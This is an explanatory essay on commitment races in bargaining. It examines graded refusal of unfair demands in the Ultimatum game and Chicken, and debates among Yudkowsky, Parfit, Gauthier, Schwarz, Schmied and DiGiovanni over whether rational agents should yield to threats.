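Waiting is now better whatever the other driver does. When drivers always yielded to a commitment, committing was better if the chance that the other driver had also committed was below 1/34.

Committing earlier doesn't help the demander either, because the chance of acceptance doesn't depend on when it committed. Ann, the simple program that always demands $9, still comes first in logical time when Ben predicts her demand. But if Ben uses graded refusal, her expected payoff is slightly less than the $5 she could have had by asking for $5. Mikhail Samin argues in *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them* (2024) that an agent is free to ignore the order in which it learned things.

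The demander can also use this policy against the responder. If the responder has bound itself to refuse anything less than $6, the demander can offer $6 with probability just under 5/6, and otherwise make a lower offer that the responder will refuse.

### How the idea developed

An earlier, non-random form of the policy appears in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which considers two agents who play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. If both cooperate throughout, they get 12 each, and if both defect throughout, they get 8 each. Suppose the second agent will cooperate in only three of the rounds, and only if the first cooperates in all four. If the first agrees, it gets 9 and the second gets 14. That is better for the first agent than the 8 it would get from mutual defection,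 but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because agents that can read its code would otherwise never offer it anything better.

But the second agent may honestly believe that (11, 13) is fair. If the first agent accepts (11, 13), it rewards others for adopting self-serving views of fairness. Yudkowsky proposed that the first agent could safely accept (10, 11). The second agent then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have had under the first agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing from its different view. The second agent can accept for the same reason, since the first gets 10 instead of the 11 that the second considers fair. Both do better than they would with (8, 8).

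More generally, each agent prepares a descending series of acceptable bargains, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each bargain is less fair to the agent than the one before, and also worse for the other side. Unless one agent has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two series should meet somewhere.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful arrangement, in which each agent gets what the *other* considers its fair share. In the example, the first agent gets 11 and the second gets 12, so both do better than with (10, 11). But neither agent's claim affects its own payoff. If the second agent declares that only (9, 14) is fair, the first drops to 9 and the second still gets 12, so the second can threaten to make harsher claims without losing anything. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose whatever hurts the other side most when their own payoff is the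 same either way. Yudkowsky's series deters them, because every step towards unfairness lowers their own payoff.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) illustrates the same weakness with a pie. If Ann destroys only what Ben takes beyond 49%, he loses nothing by claiming 70%, and he gains if she turns out to want only 30%. The commenter who invented the pirates expected the necessary penalty to shrink towards zero between sufficiently intelligent agents that could read each other's decision procedures perfectly. As the penalty shrinks, Yudkowsky's proposal approaches Armstrong's.

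Some waste may be unavoidable. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal and also give agents no incentive to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky aimed to give up as little efficiency as possible while keeping the incentives stable.

In the Ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or refuse the demander's split, so it has no bargain like (10, 11) to accept. Refusing at random creates such a bargain on average. If the responder accepts a demand for $6 just under 5/6 of the time, the demander gets slightly less than $5 on average and the responder gets about $3.33, so both do worse than with an even split.

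Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the 2013 idea. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the players choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in everyone's fair set. Garrabrant proves that such an outcome exists if, roughly, each player has a response that leaves it unexploited whatever the others do, and its set of such responses doesn't change too abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also commonly used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

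In one of Garrabrant's examples, a player who cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma loses 1 and gives the other 2, so each gets 1 if both always cooperate. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. If it gets less than 1.1, it insists that the other's payoff fall below 0.8 by a tenth of its own shortfall. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. Cooperation doesn't collapse, but the players lose nearly a quarter of the available gains because their ideas of fairness are self-serving.

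Neither treatment specifies what is fair. The ROSE value, from 2022, is an attempt to calculate a fair division that threats don't distort. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction", because the calculation averages over the orders in which the players could take the initiative. In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Suppose his favourite action gives him $41 and Alice nothing, while another gives him $20 and Alice $60. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob $21 to take the second action, just enough to match the $41 he would get from his favourite, and she keeps $39.

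Suppose Bob discovers a third action that would give him $40 and cost Alice $100. An older method, the CoCo value, counts this as a bargaining threat, so it awards Bob $110 and leaves Alice with a $30 loss. The ROSE value doesn't change, because Bob would never take the third action for its own sake.

However, the ROSE value isn't immune to all threats, since Bob can still gain from an action that hurts Alice unless she gives in. Its results can also look unfair. One commenter noted that a baker who can either hand over a finished loaf or throw it away would receive one cent for it. Some bargaining games also have several ROSE points, so the parties could still disagree about which to choose.

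The random version of the policy became better known through *planecrash*, an online story in which Yudkowsky has children learn it while dividing 12 sweets. They accept a 7:5 split with a probability slightly below 6/7, and an 8:4 split with a probability somewhat further below 6/8. In the story, refusing isn't retaliation, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. Samin extended the rule from the Ultimatum game to threats and commitments in general, and concluded that smart agents probably won't take part in commitment races.

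### What the policy requires

An agent needs a fair point before it can use graded refusal. Samin mentions the ROSE value, the Shapley value, and an intuitive sense of fairness. The Shapley value gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. In the Ultimatum game this is $5 each, but other agents may use a different standard, in which case two agents that both practise graded refusal can end up refusing each other.

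Yudkowsky connects the policy with logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, including how others act when they predict that output. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* presents occasionally refusing $4 or $3 as rational, not as a useful kind of irrationality.

But nobody has derived the fair point from the theory. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the Ultimatum game between two LDT agents had no formal solution derived from scratch, and he offered graded refusal as an informal suggestion. He did argue that a shared idea of fairness would be stable once agents had one, because an agent gains nothing by claiming more or less than others think it deserves. This explains why agents might keep to a $5 standard, but not how they would arrive at it.

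The responder must also know what the demander stands to gain and lose. Suppose a driver believes that the other driver would lose 100 in a crash, when the real loss would be only 2. If he swerves 97% of the time, a committed opponent gets 4.79 on average, far more than the 2 from the coin toss. Demanders therefore have reason to exaggerate how much a refusal would hurt them. Samin advises a responder who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in, which in Chicken guarantees a crash against an opponent who really has committed. A responder who knows a little can yield with a probability low enough to be safe.

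The demander's other opportunities matter too. Yudkowsky's 2013 post gives the example of a paperclip buyer who is offered an unfairly low price, but for only half as many paperclips. The smaller quantity is no penalty if the buyer can get the other half next door on the same terms, and so still pay less than the fair price for the full number. Some apparent threats also do no harm to whoever carries them out. A commenter on Samin's account pointed out that a bank will repossess a house because doing so is in its interest, so a homeowner who stops paying the mortgage won't deter it. In terms of the formula, if *T* is at least as large as *F*, no rate of refusal can make the demand unprofitable.

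The demander must also believe that the responder accepts unfair demands only some of the time. A responder that accepts a demand for $6 has done what one that always yields would do, so a single acceptance reveals little about its policy. It has to show its odds of accepting in some other way, perhaps by making its source code readable or by rolling dice in public. One commenter suggested publishing statistics on how it acted in similar situations. Another argued that its choice only needs to be unpredictable to the other side, not truly random.

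Refusals must also be final. If a responder judges each offer separately, a demander can ask for $9, then $8, and so on down to $5 until the responder accepts, and will get $8.33 on average. The responder could decide to accept only a fair offer after one refusal, but Samin points out that the demander would still get about $7. He suggests refusing every opening offer from a known haggler and deciding at random only on their final one. A commenter objected that people sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as when their alternative falls through, but knew of no strategy that allowed for this without being exploitable.

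Finally, the policy does better than yielding only if some demanders anticipate it. Suppose every demander would ask a yielder for $9, leaving it $1. A responder that uses graded refusal gets $5 from each demander who foresees the policy and asks for a fair share, and an average of $0.56 from each of the rest. It does better than the yielder if more than one demander in ten foresees the policy. The threshold is higher in Chicken, because refusing to swerve for a committed driver causes a crash. There, graded refusal beats always swerving only if it deters about half of the drivers who would otherwise commit.

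### Demands from a rock

The hardest case is a demander that can no longer respond to anything, such as a rock with "$9" painted on it. Refusing can't change the rock's demand, and accepting gets the responder $1. But if responders accept unfair demands from rocks, an ambitious demander has a reason to make itself just as unable to respond.

Samin originally advised treating a stone marked "Threat" like any other opponent, because agents that do this will have fewer stones thrown at them. A commenter objected that a driver will obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, or an animal too simple to predict anyone's reactions. Agents would therefore still have an incentive to pose as part of nature.

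Samin answered that the driver's choice should depend on why the boulder is there. If it came loose by itself, swerving doesn't bring down more boulders, so the driver should swerve. If somebody sent it, or turned themselves into it, because they expected drivers to swerve, the driver should treat it as a threat. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in 2016. An agent facing a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9 should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55% if it believes somebody designed the robot. But it would be foolish to reject a field's harvest because the amount of grain is "unfair".

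On this view, the refusal is aimed at whoever decided to build or become the rock. That person made the decision before the rock existed and could take the likely response into account. Another commenter on Samin's account added that the real opponent is whoever sends a rock and collects the proceeds. The same applies to a company that sends staff with no authority to negotiate.

A demander could try to hide where its rock came from. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* replied that this would stop working if it became common, because responders would start to suspect every rock. But to deter people from planting $9 rocks, a responder that can't tell them from natural ones has to refuse both more than 4/9 of the time. Each natural rock then costs it at least 44 cents on average.

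According to the 2025 essay, rocks pose no serious problem, since they are either too stupid to matter or made by more intelligent beings, who are then the real negotiating partners. In April 2025 its author found what might be a fatal flaw in this argument. A responder could yield, as an exception, to rocks whose makers committed without being influenced by whether the responder would make this exception. Yielding to these rocks gains the responder $1 each time and doesn't encourage anyone to make more of them, because the exception excludes everyone it could have encouraged. But if responders reason this way, turning into a rock benefits agents that do it without knowing that it will, and the race could then start again.

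How much this exception covers depends on what counts as influence. Suppose Ann binds herself to demand $9 because she believes that agents in general give in, and has never thought about Ben. Samin would still have Ben refuse, since Ann bound herself because she expected somebody to yield. The case for the exception is that Ben's policy played no part in her decision. But if many agents reason as Ben does, their shared policy helps determine whether Ann's belief about agents in general is true, and a reasonably well-informed Ann would take account of it. The 2025 author came to think that even a simple mind might be influenced in this way, because it could imagine some of the simpler procedures that make up a more complex mind's decisions, and was no longer certain that commitment races end fairly.

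## Whether refusing a commitment is consequentialist reasoning

A responder that refuses a binding demand for $6 gives up $4 and gets nothing in return. An agent that judges each act by its consequences, as Kokotajlo's narrow consequentialist does, therefore has to accept. Graded refusal accepts most of the time, but it also fails this test, because an agent that only compares the two acts has no reason to roll a die. If it rolled one anyway and the die came up "refuse", it would still do better to accept.

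But an agent can also judge its policy, meaning its planned response to every demand it might face, by the consequences of having that policy, including what other agents do because they expect it. Graded refusal can pass this test because it does better than yielding when enough demanders foresee it. If demanders can ask only for $5 or $6, and those who don't foresee the policy ask for $6, graded refusal does better than yielding once more than two in five demanders foresee it. No other acceptance rate would then do better.

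Whether consequentialists race therefore depends on whether they judge single acts or policies. Agents that judge single acts have a motive to race, because each can expect its commitment to make the other give in, if the other learns of it in time. Agents that judge policies need not give in, and committing first gains nothing against an agent that won't. Some agents that judge policies might still race, since a policy of making harsh demands could also benefit whoever adopts it.

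Philosophers have often used "consequentialist" for both kinds of judgement. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) applies consequentialism to anything that can make outcomes better or worse, including desires, dispositions, beliefs and even the colour of people's eyes. He adds that a consequentialist may care about past events and what people deserve, and so aim for history as a whole to go well. A responder that refuses $6 because it thinks extortion should not be rewarded could be a consequentialist in this wide sense, though not in Kokotajlo's. One difficulty with the wide sense is that the best disposition to have may lead to acts that the same theory condemns.

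### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Parfit develops the difficulty mainly for the Self-interest Theory, according to which the rational act is the one that will be best for the agent. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber might kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Neither threats nor torture can then get him to open the safe, so the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because it was rational for the man to take a drug that makes him act irrationally.

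Another of Parfit's examples is closer to a commitment race. He defines a threat as an announcement that I will do something worse for both of us unless you comply. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats and a threat-ignorer always ignores other people's, even when this is worse for them. If everyone is otherwise self-interested and unable to deceive anyone, a threat-fulfiller can get the largest share of the proceeds by announcing that he won't cooperate without it. He is in the same position as the committed demander in the Ultimatum game. Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, because a threat-fulfiller has no reason to make a threat if he knows that it will fail and that he will then carry it out to his own detriment.

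Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller and uses a bomb that could destroy the island to make the other his slave. Killing the master wouldn't help the slave, because the bomb goes off unless the master regularly dials a secret number. Instead, the slave visibly turns himself into a threat-ignorer, and his slavery ends. Parfit remarks that the master foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore such a change. A more careful master would have committed to this in advance, and the result would then have depended on who acted first.

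One day the master forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, because the benefit was large and almost certain. But he thinks it was irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut, because the slave knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for nobody. The slave had also made himself believe that ignoring threats is rational, but Parfit replies that a useful belief can still be false.

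If Parfit is right, it can be rational to adopt a policy of graded refusal but irrational to refuse when a binding demand for $6 arrives. He could agree with Yudkowsky about which policy to have and still think refusing is a mistake.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected this split between dispositions and acts. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would gain by harvesting together, but the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and has nothing to gain by returning the favour. If he always does what is best for him at the time, his neighbour will foresee this and refuse to help, and each will harvest alone. A farmer who can sincerely promise to return the help does better than he would alone, even though he then has to keep the promise.

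Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, taking into account both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible, such as sincere promises. On this view, an act is rational if it results from rational deliberation, even if a different act would have better consequences at the time.

Gauthier applies this to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A donor who is very good at reading intentions will give you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By morning the donor has either paid or not, so drinking it brings you only the illness. Kavka thought drinking it could not be rational, but Gauthier would drink it. He points out that it would clearly be worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a timed device ready to pour the toxin into your mouth,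 if this convinced the donor. Deciding to drink gets you the same million without the uncomfortable night.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes two ways of handling such plans. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will prefer at each later stage and considers only plans he would then be willing to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best overall plan and sticks to it, even when he would otherwise prefer to do something else. The sophisticated chooser gives up the million or looks for a way to change his later preferences, while the resolute chooser drinks the toxin.

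To resist a $6 demand, a sophisticated responder also needs something like the couch, and has to install it before the demander decides what to ask for. A resolute responder only needs to have decided to refuse. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that if resoluteness can be rational, paying to remove one's own options may be needlessly roundabout. But resoluteness alone doesn't end the race, because demanders can be resolute too, and a plan to refuse deters only those who know about it.

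Gauthier thinks a rational agent shouldn't stick to a foolish commitment, meaning one that leaves the agent worse off if it keeps it than if it had never made one. The farmer's promise passes this test, because he keeps it only after receiving help. A single threat normally fails the test, because the agent has to carry it out only if it hasn't worked. A standing policy of making threats can pass if the gains from successful threats outweigh the losses from failed ones. But no rational policy can include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, whose failure would lose the agent more than the whole policy could gain. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence as rational, and now thought he had overlooked this limit.

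In Chicken, a driver with a policy of going straight gains 3 compared with the coin toss whenever the other driver swerves, and loses 102 in a crash. By Gauthier's test, he can rationally go through with a crash only if the policy brings more than 34 successes for each one. (The test applies only to drivers who can still change their minds. A driver who has thrown away the steering wheel has nothing left to decide.)

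The test also limits when refusing is rational. Compared with always accepting $6 demands, a responder gains $1 each time its policy gets a demander to ask for $5 instead, and loses $4 each time it refuses. Refusing is therefore rational by this standard if the policy deters more than four $6 demands for every one it refuses. In a single game with no wider policy behind it, refusing a demand that has already arrived fails the test. This is a problem for Yudkowsky, whose argument is supposed to apply to one-shot games. But Gauthier also suggested, without pursuing the idea, that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resistance, and that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people. Yudkowsky makes a very similar claim about commitment races.

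Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objected that Gauthier had to keep revising his account of which dispositions an agent should act on. Gauthier once accepted that refusing the coconut was rational. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better, and the slave loses that reason when he hears the fatal threat.

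Parfit then changed the story so that the slave would have died long ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has been good for him overall, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse and die, even though he would soon be free if he gave up the coconut. Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by counting only dispositions that are useful at the moment of acting. But it would then be rational to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break a promise in secret, and Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises is rational.

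Gauthier had also argued that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. Parfit answered that a successful policy of this kind requires only the disposition to act, and that the harmful acts are unwelcome side effects. David Lewis had likewise held that it could be rational to intend nuclear retaliation but irrational to retaliate.

Parfit notes that his theory and Gauthier's agree about which dispositions to acquire and differ only over whether acting on them is rational. A demander predicting whether a responder will give in can ignore this difference, but the responder's own view of which theory is right may affect what it does. Gauthier thought that nobody could form an intention to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit allowed that this belief might make such dispositions harder to acquire, perhaps requiring drugs or hypnosis. If so,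 agents that share Parfit's view may need a device to make them refusers, whereas those that share Gauthier's can become refusers just by deciding to.

### Functional decision theory and blackmail

Yudkowsky connects graded refusal with logical decision theory. One form of that theory, functional decision theory (FDT), is meant to make rational acts the same ones that useful dispositions produce. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats an agent's decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In a similar way, a good predictor's model of an agent reaches the same decision as the agent.

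In one of their examples, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim. Once the program is running, only a payment from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer can predict what the victim will do, and runs the program only if she expects to be paid. A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays, because paying costs less than exposure. A victim who follows FDT considers what would happen if its decision function produced a refusal in such cases. The blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and not run the program. So the FDT agent refuses, even if the program is already running.

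An FDT agent can do this without having planned it, whereas a resolute chooser needs an earlier plan to stick to. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents need no binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly". This helps explain why Yudkowsky thinks nobody can gain an advantage over him by committing before he does.

The case for refusing depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts whether a victim will pay. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000, the blackmailer wants $1,000, and her predictions are wrong with probability *e*. Someone who always refuses is blackmailed only when the prediction is wrong, and loses $1,000,000 × *e* on average. Someone who always pays is blackmailed only when the prediction is right, and loses $1,000 × (1 − *e*) on average. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than once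 in 1,001 cases.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) recommends choosing between whole policies instead of single actions, and credits Gauthier with advocating this earlier. It points out that if somebody was about to steal a CDT agent's source code, the agent would pay for the chance to bind itself to refuse blackmail. The agent therefore regards refusing as the better policy before the theft, but it pays the blackmailer if it hasn't bound itself by the time a threat arrives.

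The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on FDT for a journal and later published his criticisms. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines somebody who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. He assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even an FDT agent could be blackmailed. He also assumes that the victim will never face anything similar again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers, and the victim can no longer avoid the present threat. Schwarz concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

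Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT looks better if the comparison also counts the threats that refusers never receive. Schwarz accepts that this wider comparison makes sense, and says an engineer designing an agent would make it. But the engineer might still prefer CDT in a world where somebody punishes FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is unfair to reward or punish agents for how they reach their decisions, but not for the choices a predictor expects them to make.

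In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a CDT agent in his place would stay childless and be happier. The example works because an FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT in general gave different advice, not just what follows from its own disposition.

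Schwarz's more technical complaint is that an agent using FDT has to suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have, which is mathematically impossible. Nobody has a good general account of what would follow from supposing this, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as an open problem. A responder facing a $6 demand would need such an account to work out what the demander would have asked for if the responder's decision function had been different.

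Schwarz suggests building agents that refuse blackmail by changing what they care about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather see itself and the blackmailer both ruined than pay. Similarly, a responder that would give up more than $4 to avoid rewarding an unfair demand refuses to settle for $4. This refusal has the best consequences by the responder's own values, even when judged as a single act. Such a responder still isn't a narrow consequentialist, because it cares about how the demand came about.

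Pride of a fixed strength makes a responder either always accept a $6 demand or always refuse it. A group of responders whose pride differs from person to person could produce something like graded refusal without anyone choosing at random. If avoiding the insult is worth more than $4 to slightly over a sixth of them, a demander who asks for $6 will succeed just under 5/6 of the time. This could partly explain why 79% of people accepted such demands in the experiment Yudkowsky cites.

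### A theory of commitment instead of choice

In his 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied tries to reconcile the two camps. (LessWrong is an online forum where people have developed much of the work on FDT and similar theories.) Under his proposal, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational. He argues that everybody agrees people should bind themselves in advance to refuse blackmail if they can. He therefore recommends a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Anyone who makes this commitment will act as FDT recommends.

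Schmied's hardest case is adapted from one by the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor that makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected the person to choose the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. The boxes are transparent, so the person can see the bomb. Somebody who has made the great commitment takes the left-hand box and burns to death, because in advance a tiny risk of death seemed better than almost certainly spending hours cleaning. Schmied thinks this is easier to understand as loyalty to one's past self than as a rational choice.

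The proposal closely resembles Parfit's rational irrationality, with FDT used to select the disposition. Schmied doesn't regard it as the final answer, because he thinks nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions that FDT raises. In a comment on Schmied's essay, Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, objected to conceding the word "rational" before people had ruled out a more elegant account on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments.

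Treating FDT as a commitment also raises the question of timing again. Schmied urges readers to make the great commitment as soon as possible, and counts to three so that they can do it together. One reader reported that part of his brain was screaming that it would be extremely stupid to do this without thinking it through. Kokotajlo had described the same tension in 2019. He argued that consequentialist agents have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as they can, that is, to follow whichever policy looked best given their earlier beliefs, and that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Schmied leaves the details of what the great commitment covers for later, so a responder in the Ultimatum game would still have to work out how much it had committed to insist on.

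### Does any decision theory produce graded refusal?

No stated decision theory produces the whole policy. Under CDT and EDT, the responder accepts any binding demand that leaves it something. A responder that chooses its policy by its consequences, and expects the demander to foresee that policy and best-respond to it, goes too far the other way and refuses every demand above one cent. If the demander does respond as expected, it asks for one cent and the responder gets $9.99. This responder is as much of a bully as a demander that commits to asking for $9.99.

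The calculation using demands of $5 and $6 favoured graded refusal because it ruled out demands below $5, which built in $5 as the fair point. Concern for consequences can explain how often to accept larger demands, but the fair point has to come from another source.

In the thread under Kokotajlo's essay, Wei Dai said he could not turn Yudkowsky's example into a decision theory, and that others who had worked on the problem seemed to have got stuck at roughly the same place. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He thought it plausible that the solution is for everyone to try to win the races by being as clever as possible, making the best commitments they can as quickly as they can while limiting the downsides. He also raised the possibility of a messy mixture of racing and cooperating. He did not want readers to conclude that people roughly know what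 agents should do and only have to get AI systems to do it.

Yudkowsky conceded that the structural issue was unresolved and that he had no good way to derive a solution from first principles. He didn't withdraw his claim that sane agents avoid commitment races, but that claim depends on his expectation that a theory with the properties he described exists, and nobody has written one down yet.

Kokotajlo also accepted that the problem might be fundamental, with no simple decision procedure like CDT, EDT or the updateless theories doing well among many different agents that learn about each other and modify themselves. He thought even most humans might do better than the best such procedure. He therefore suggested considering less tidy procedures, such as that of an idealised wise person with plenty of time and good tools.

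He also suggested an ordinary agent that maximises expected utility but has an added rule against letting others exploit it. The agent would run a classifier on the situations it imagines and avoid actions the classifier labels as exploitation. Kokotajlo suspected that giving exploitation a huge negative value might amount to the same thing, which would make the agent much like Schwarz's proud one. Such an agent could refuse unfair demands without anyone first solving the theoretical problem. But opponents might find forms of exploitation the classifier misses, and a classifier that flags too much would make the agent turn down good deals. Its designers would still have to decide what counts as exploitation.

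### Is it foolish to follow CDT or EDT?

An agent that follows CDT or EDT and accepts $4 from a demander that can't back down has applied its theory correctly. It has the facts right, and no other option would leave it with more money. If it is foolish, the fault must lie in the theory or in the disposition to yield.

The disposition to yield is often foolish, because an agent that others know will yield invites large demands. But a competent CDT agent can work this out too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such an agent would gladly bind itself to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, provided the binding took effect before the predictor made her prediction. Parfit's slave, who was purely self-interested at the time, turned himself into a threat-ignorer for a similar reason. So an agent that could easily have become a refuser in time to deter demands, but didn't, was foolish even by the standards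 of CDT, while an agent that never had the chance was only unlucky.

This undermines the claim that only foolish agents race. A CDT agent benefits from binding itself only if doing so can still affect what the other side does. Once a demander has predicted that the agent will yield and has fixed its demand, becoming a refuser just costs the agent money. A CDT agent that understands this has good reason to bind itself early, while one that has never thought about it sees no reason to hurry. An FDT agent can safely wait as long as other agents' demands depend on what it will eventually decide. If a demand doesn't depend on that decision, refusing it costs the FDT agent $4, as it would any other agent.

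## When both sides refuse to adapt to the other

Graded refusal deters a demander only if the demander considers the responder's policy before choosing a demand. The demander may ignore that policy for the same reason the responder refuses to adapt to demands. An agent that adapts to commitments gives others a reason to make them. If both sides reason this way, neither adapts to the other's policy, and they can end up with incompatible demands.

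The main objection to Yudkowsky's position, which DiGiovanni set out in 2023, is that both sides may refuse to adapt to each other. DiGiovanni uses the term "Fair Policy" for committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He grants for the sake of argument that agents who want a fair split would all choose the same one. Even then, he argues, the policy solves the whole problem only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if an agent's opponents best-respond to it. He finds neither assumption plausible.

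### Agreeing to cooperate and agreeing on a split

Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which agents can solve if they can read each other's code. A program can cooperate if the other player's program is an exact copy of it, and defect otherwise. If both players use this program, neither gains by switching to another, because the other player would then defect. DiGiovanni points out that even a CDT agent can use such a program, and he thinks it plausible that advanced AI systems will be able to make such conditional commitments. He calls collective action problems "problems posed by nature", which the parties can solve by becoming more capable.

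In a bargaining problem, the parties also have to agree on which program to copy. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10. Ann's program splits the money evenly with any program that accepts an even split, and Ben's takes $7 and leaves $3 for any program that accepts those terms. Both programs are conditional commitments to cooperate, but neither condition is met, so Ann and Ben get nothing.

DiGiovanni notes that even the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a bargaining problem if the players can let a shared random device choose the outcome. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Ben's program could insist that both cooperate 70% of the time and that only Ann cooperates the other 30%. Ann would then get 2.1 on average and Ben 3.6. If the alternative is mutual defection, Ann's best response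 is to accept. Mutual cooperation is an obvious compromise here because the players' positions are identical, but several divisions can look fair when their positions differ.

### Will capable agents share a policy?

Agents under pressure to commit before they communicate can't check whether the other side has adopted the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni argues that to rely on it anyway, each would have to think that its own decision settles the other's, because both reason in the same way. He doubts that sharing a decision theory is enough for this. Two agents might both try to follow FDT but model the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible.

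In a later essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni adds that the agents may not have the same evidence when they commit. He expects rational agents to fall into several clusters, where only members of the same cluster can predict each other accurately from their similarity. He also quotes Pearce's 1984 warning to game theorists that a player can work out an opponent's choice by imagining himself in the opponent's position only if that position has a single rational choice, and that the basic assumptions about rationality don't guarantee one.

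How well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining, so capable agents may not converge on one best method the way they presumably would in arithmetic. An AI system that has mostly dealt with agents that yield will have learned that large demands work, while one that has mostly dealt with agents that refuse will have learned the opposite. Both could be right about the agents they have met. Agents could also become powerful enough to bargain over high stakes before they are extremely good at bargaining.

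A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2023 essay replied that CDT agents would commit to acting as logical decision theory recommends, or lose resources to agents that did. DiGiovanni answered that competition favours agents whose dispositions lead those who observe them to treat them well. It doesn't similarly favour restraint that the other side can't see before it commits. An agent whose restraint is hidden gives up $4 if it asks for $5 when its opponent would have accepted a demand for $9.

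The commenter also suggested that agents could have ordinary reasons to moderate their demands. An agent might have read its opponent's code and found that the opponent rejects high demands, or it might expect most agents to accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important. But a demander can hope that the responder will notice a binding demand and moderate its position, just as the responder hopes that the demander will notice a binding refusal. And if some agents may already be committed to high demands, insisting on a fair split with everyone is risky too. He was disputing the claim that capable agents would always avoid catastrophic conflict, and neither possibility establishes that claim.

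*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, by Martín Soto, gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence will solve this problem. As a player gets smarter, beating a human at Go gets easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't. Soto thinks reaching a Pareto-optimal bargain is more like playing the copy, because smarter agents get better both at coordinating and at taking a little more than their share. Their ability to coordinate might improve faster, but he regards that as an extra assumption that needs its own defence.

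### Will the other side adapt?

Not everyone would need to agree on the Fair Policy if opponents best-responded to it. But someone who uses the policy has deliberately chosen it independently of the opponent's policy, to avoid being exploitable. DiGiovanni asks why such a person should be confident that the opponent won't follow similar logic. The opponent may reason that many agents will comply with an unconditional demand, and so make one.

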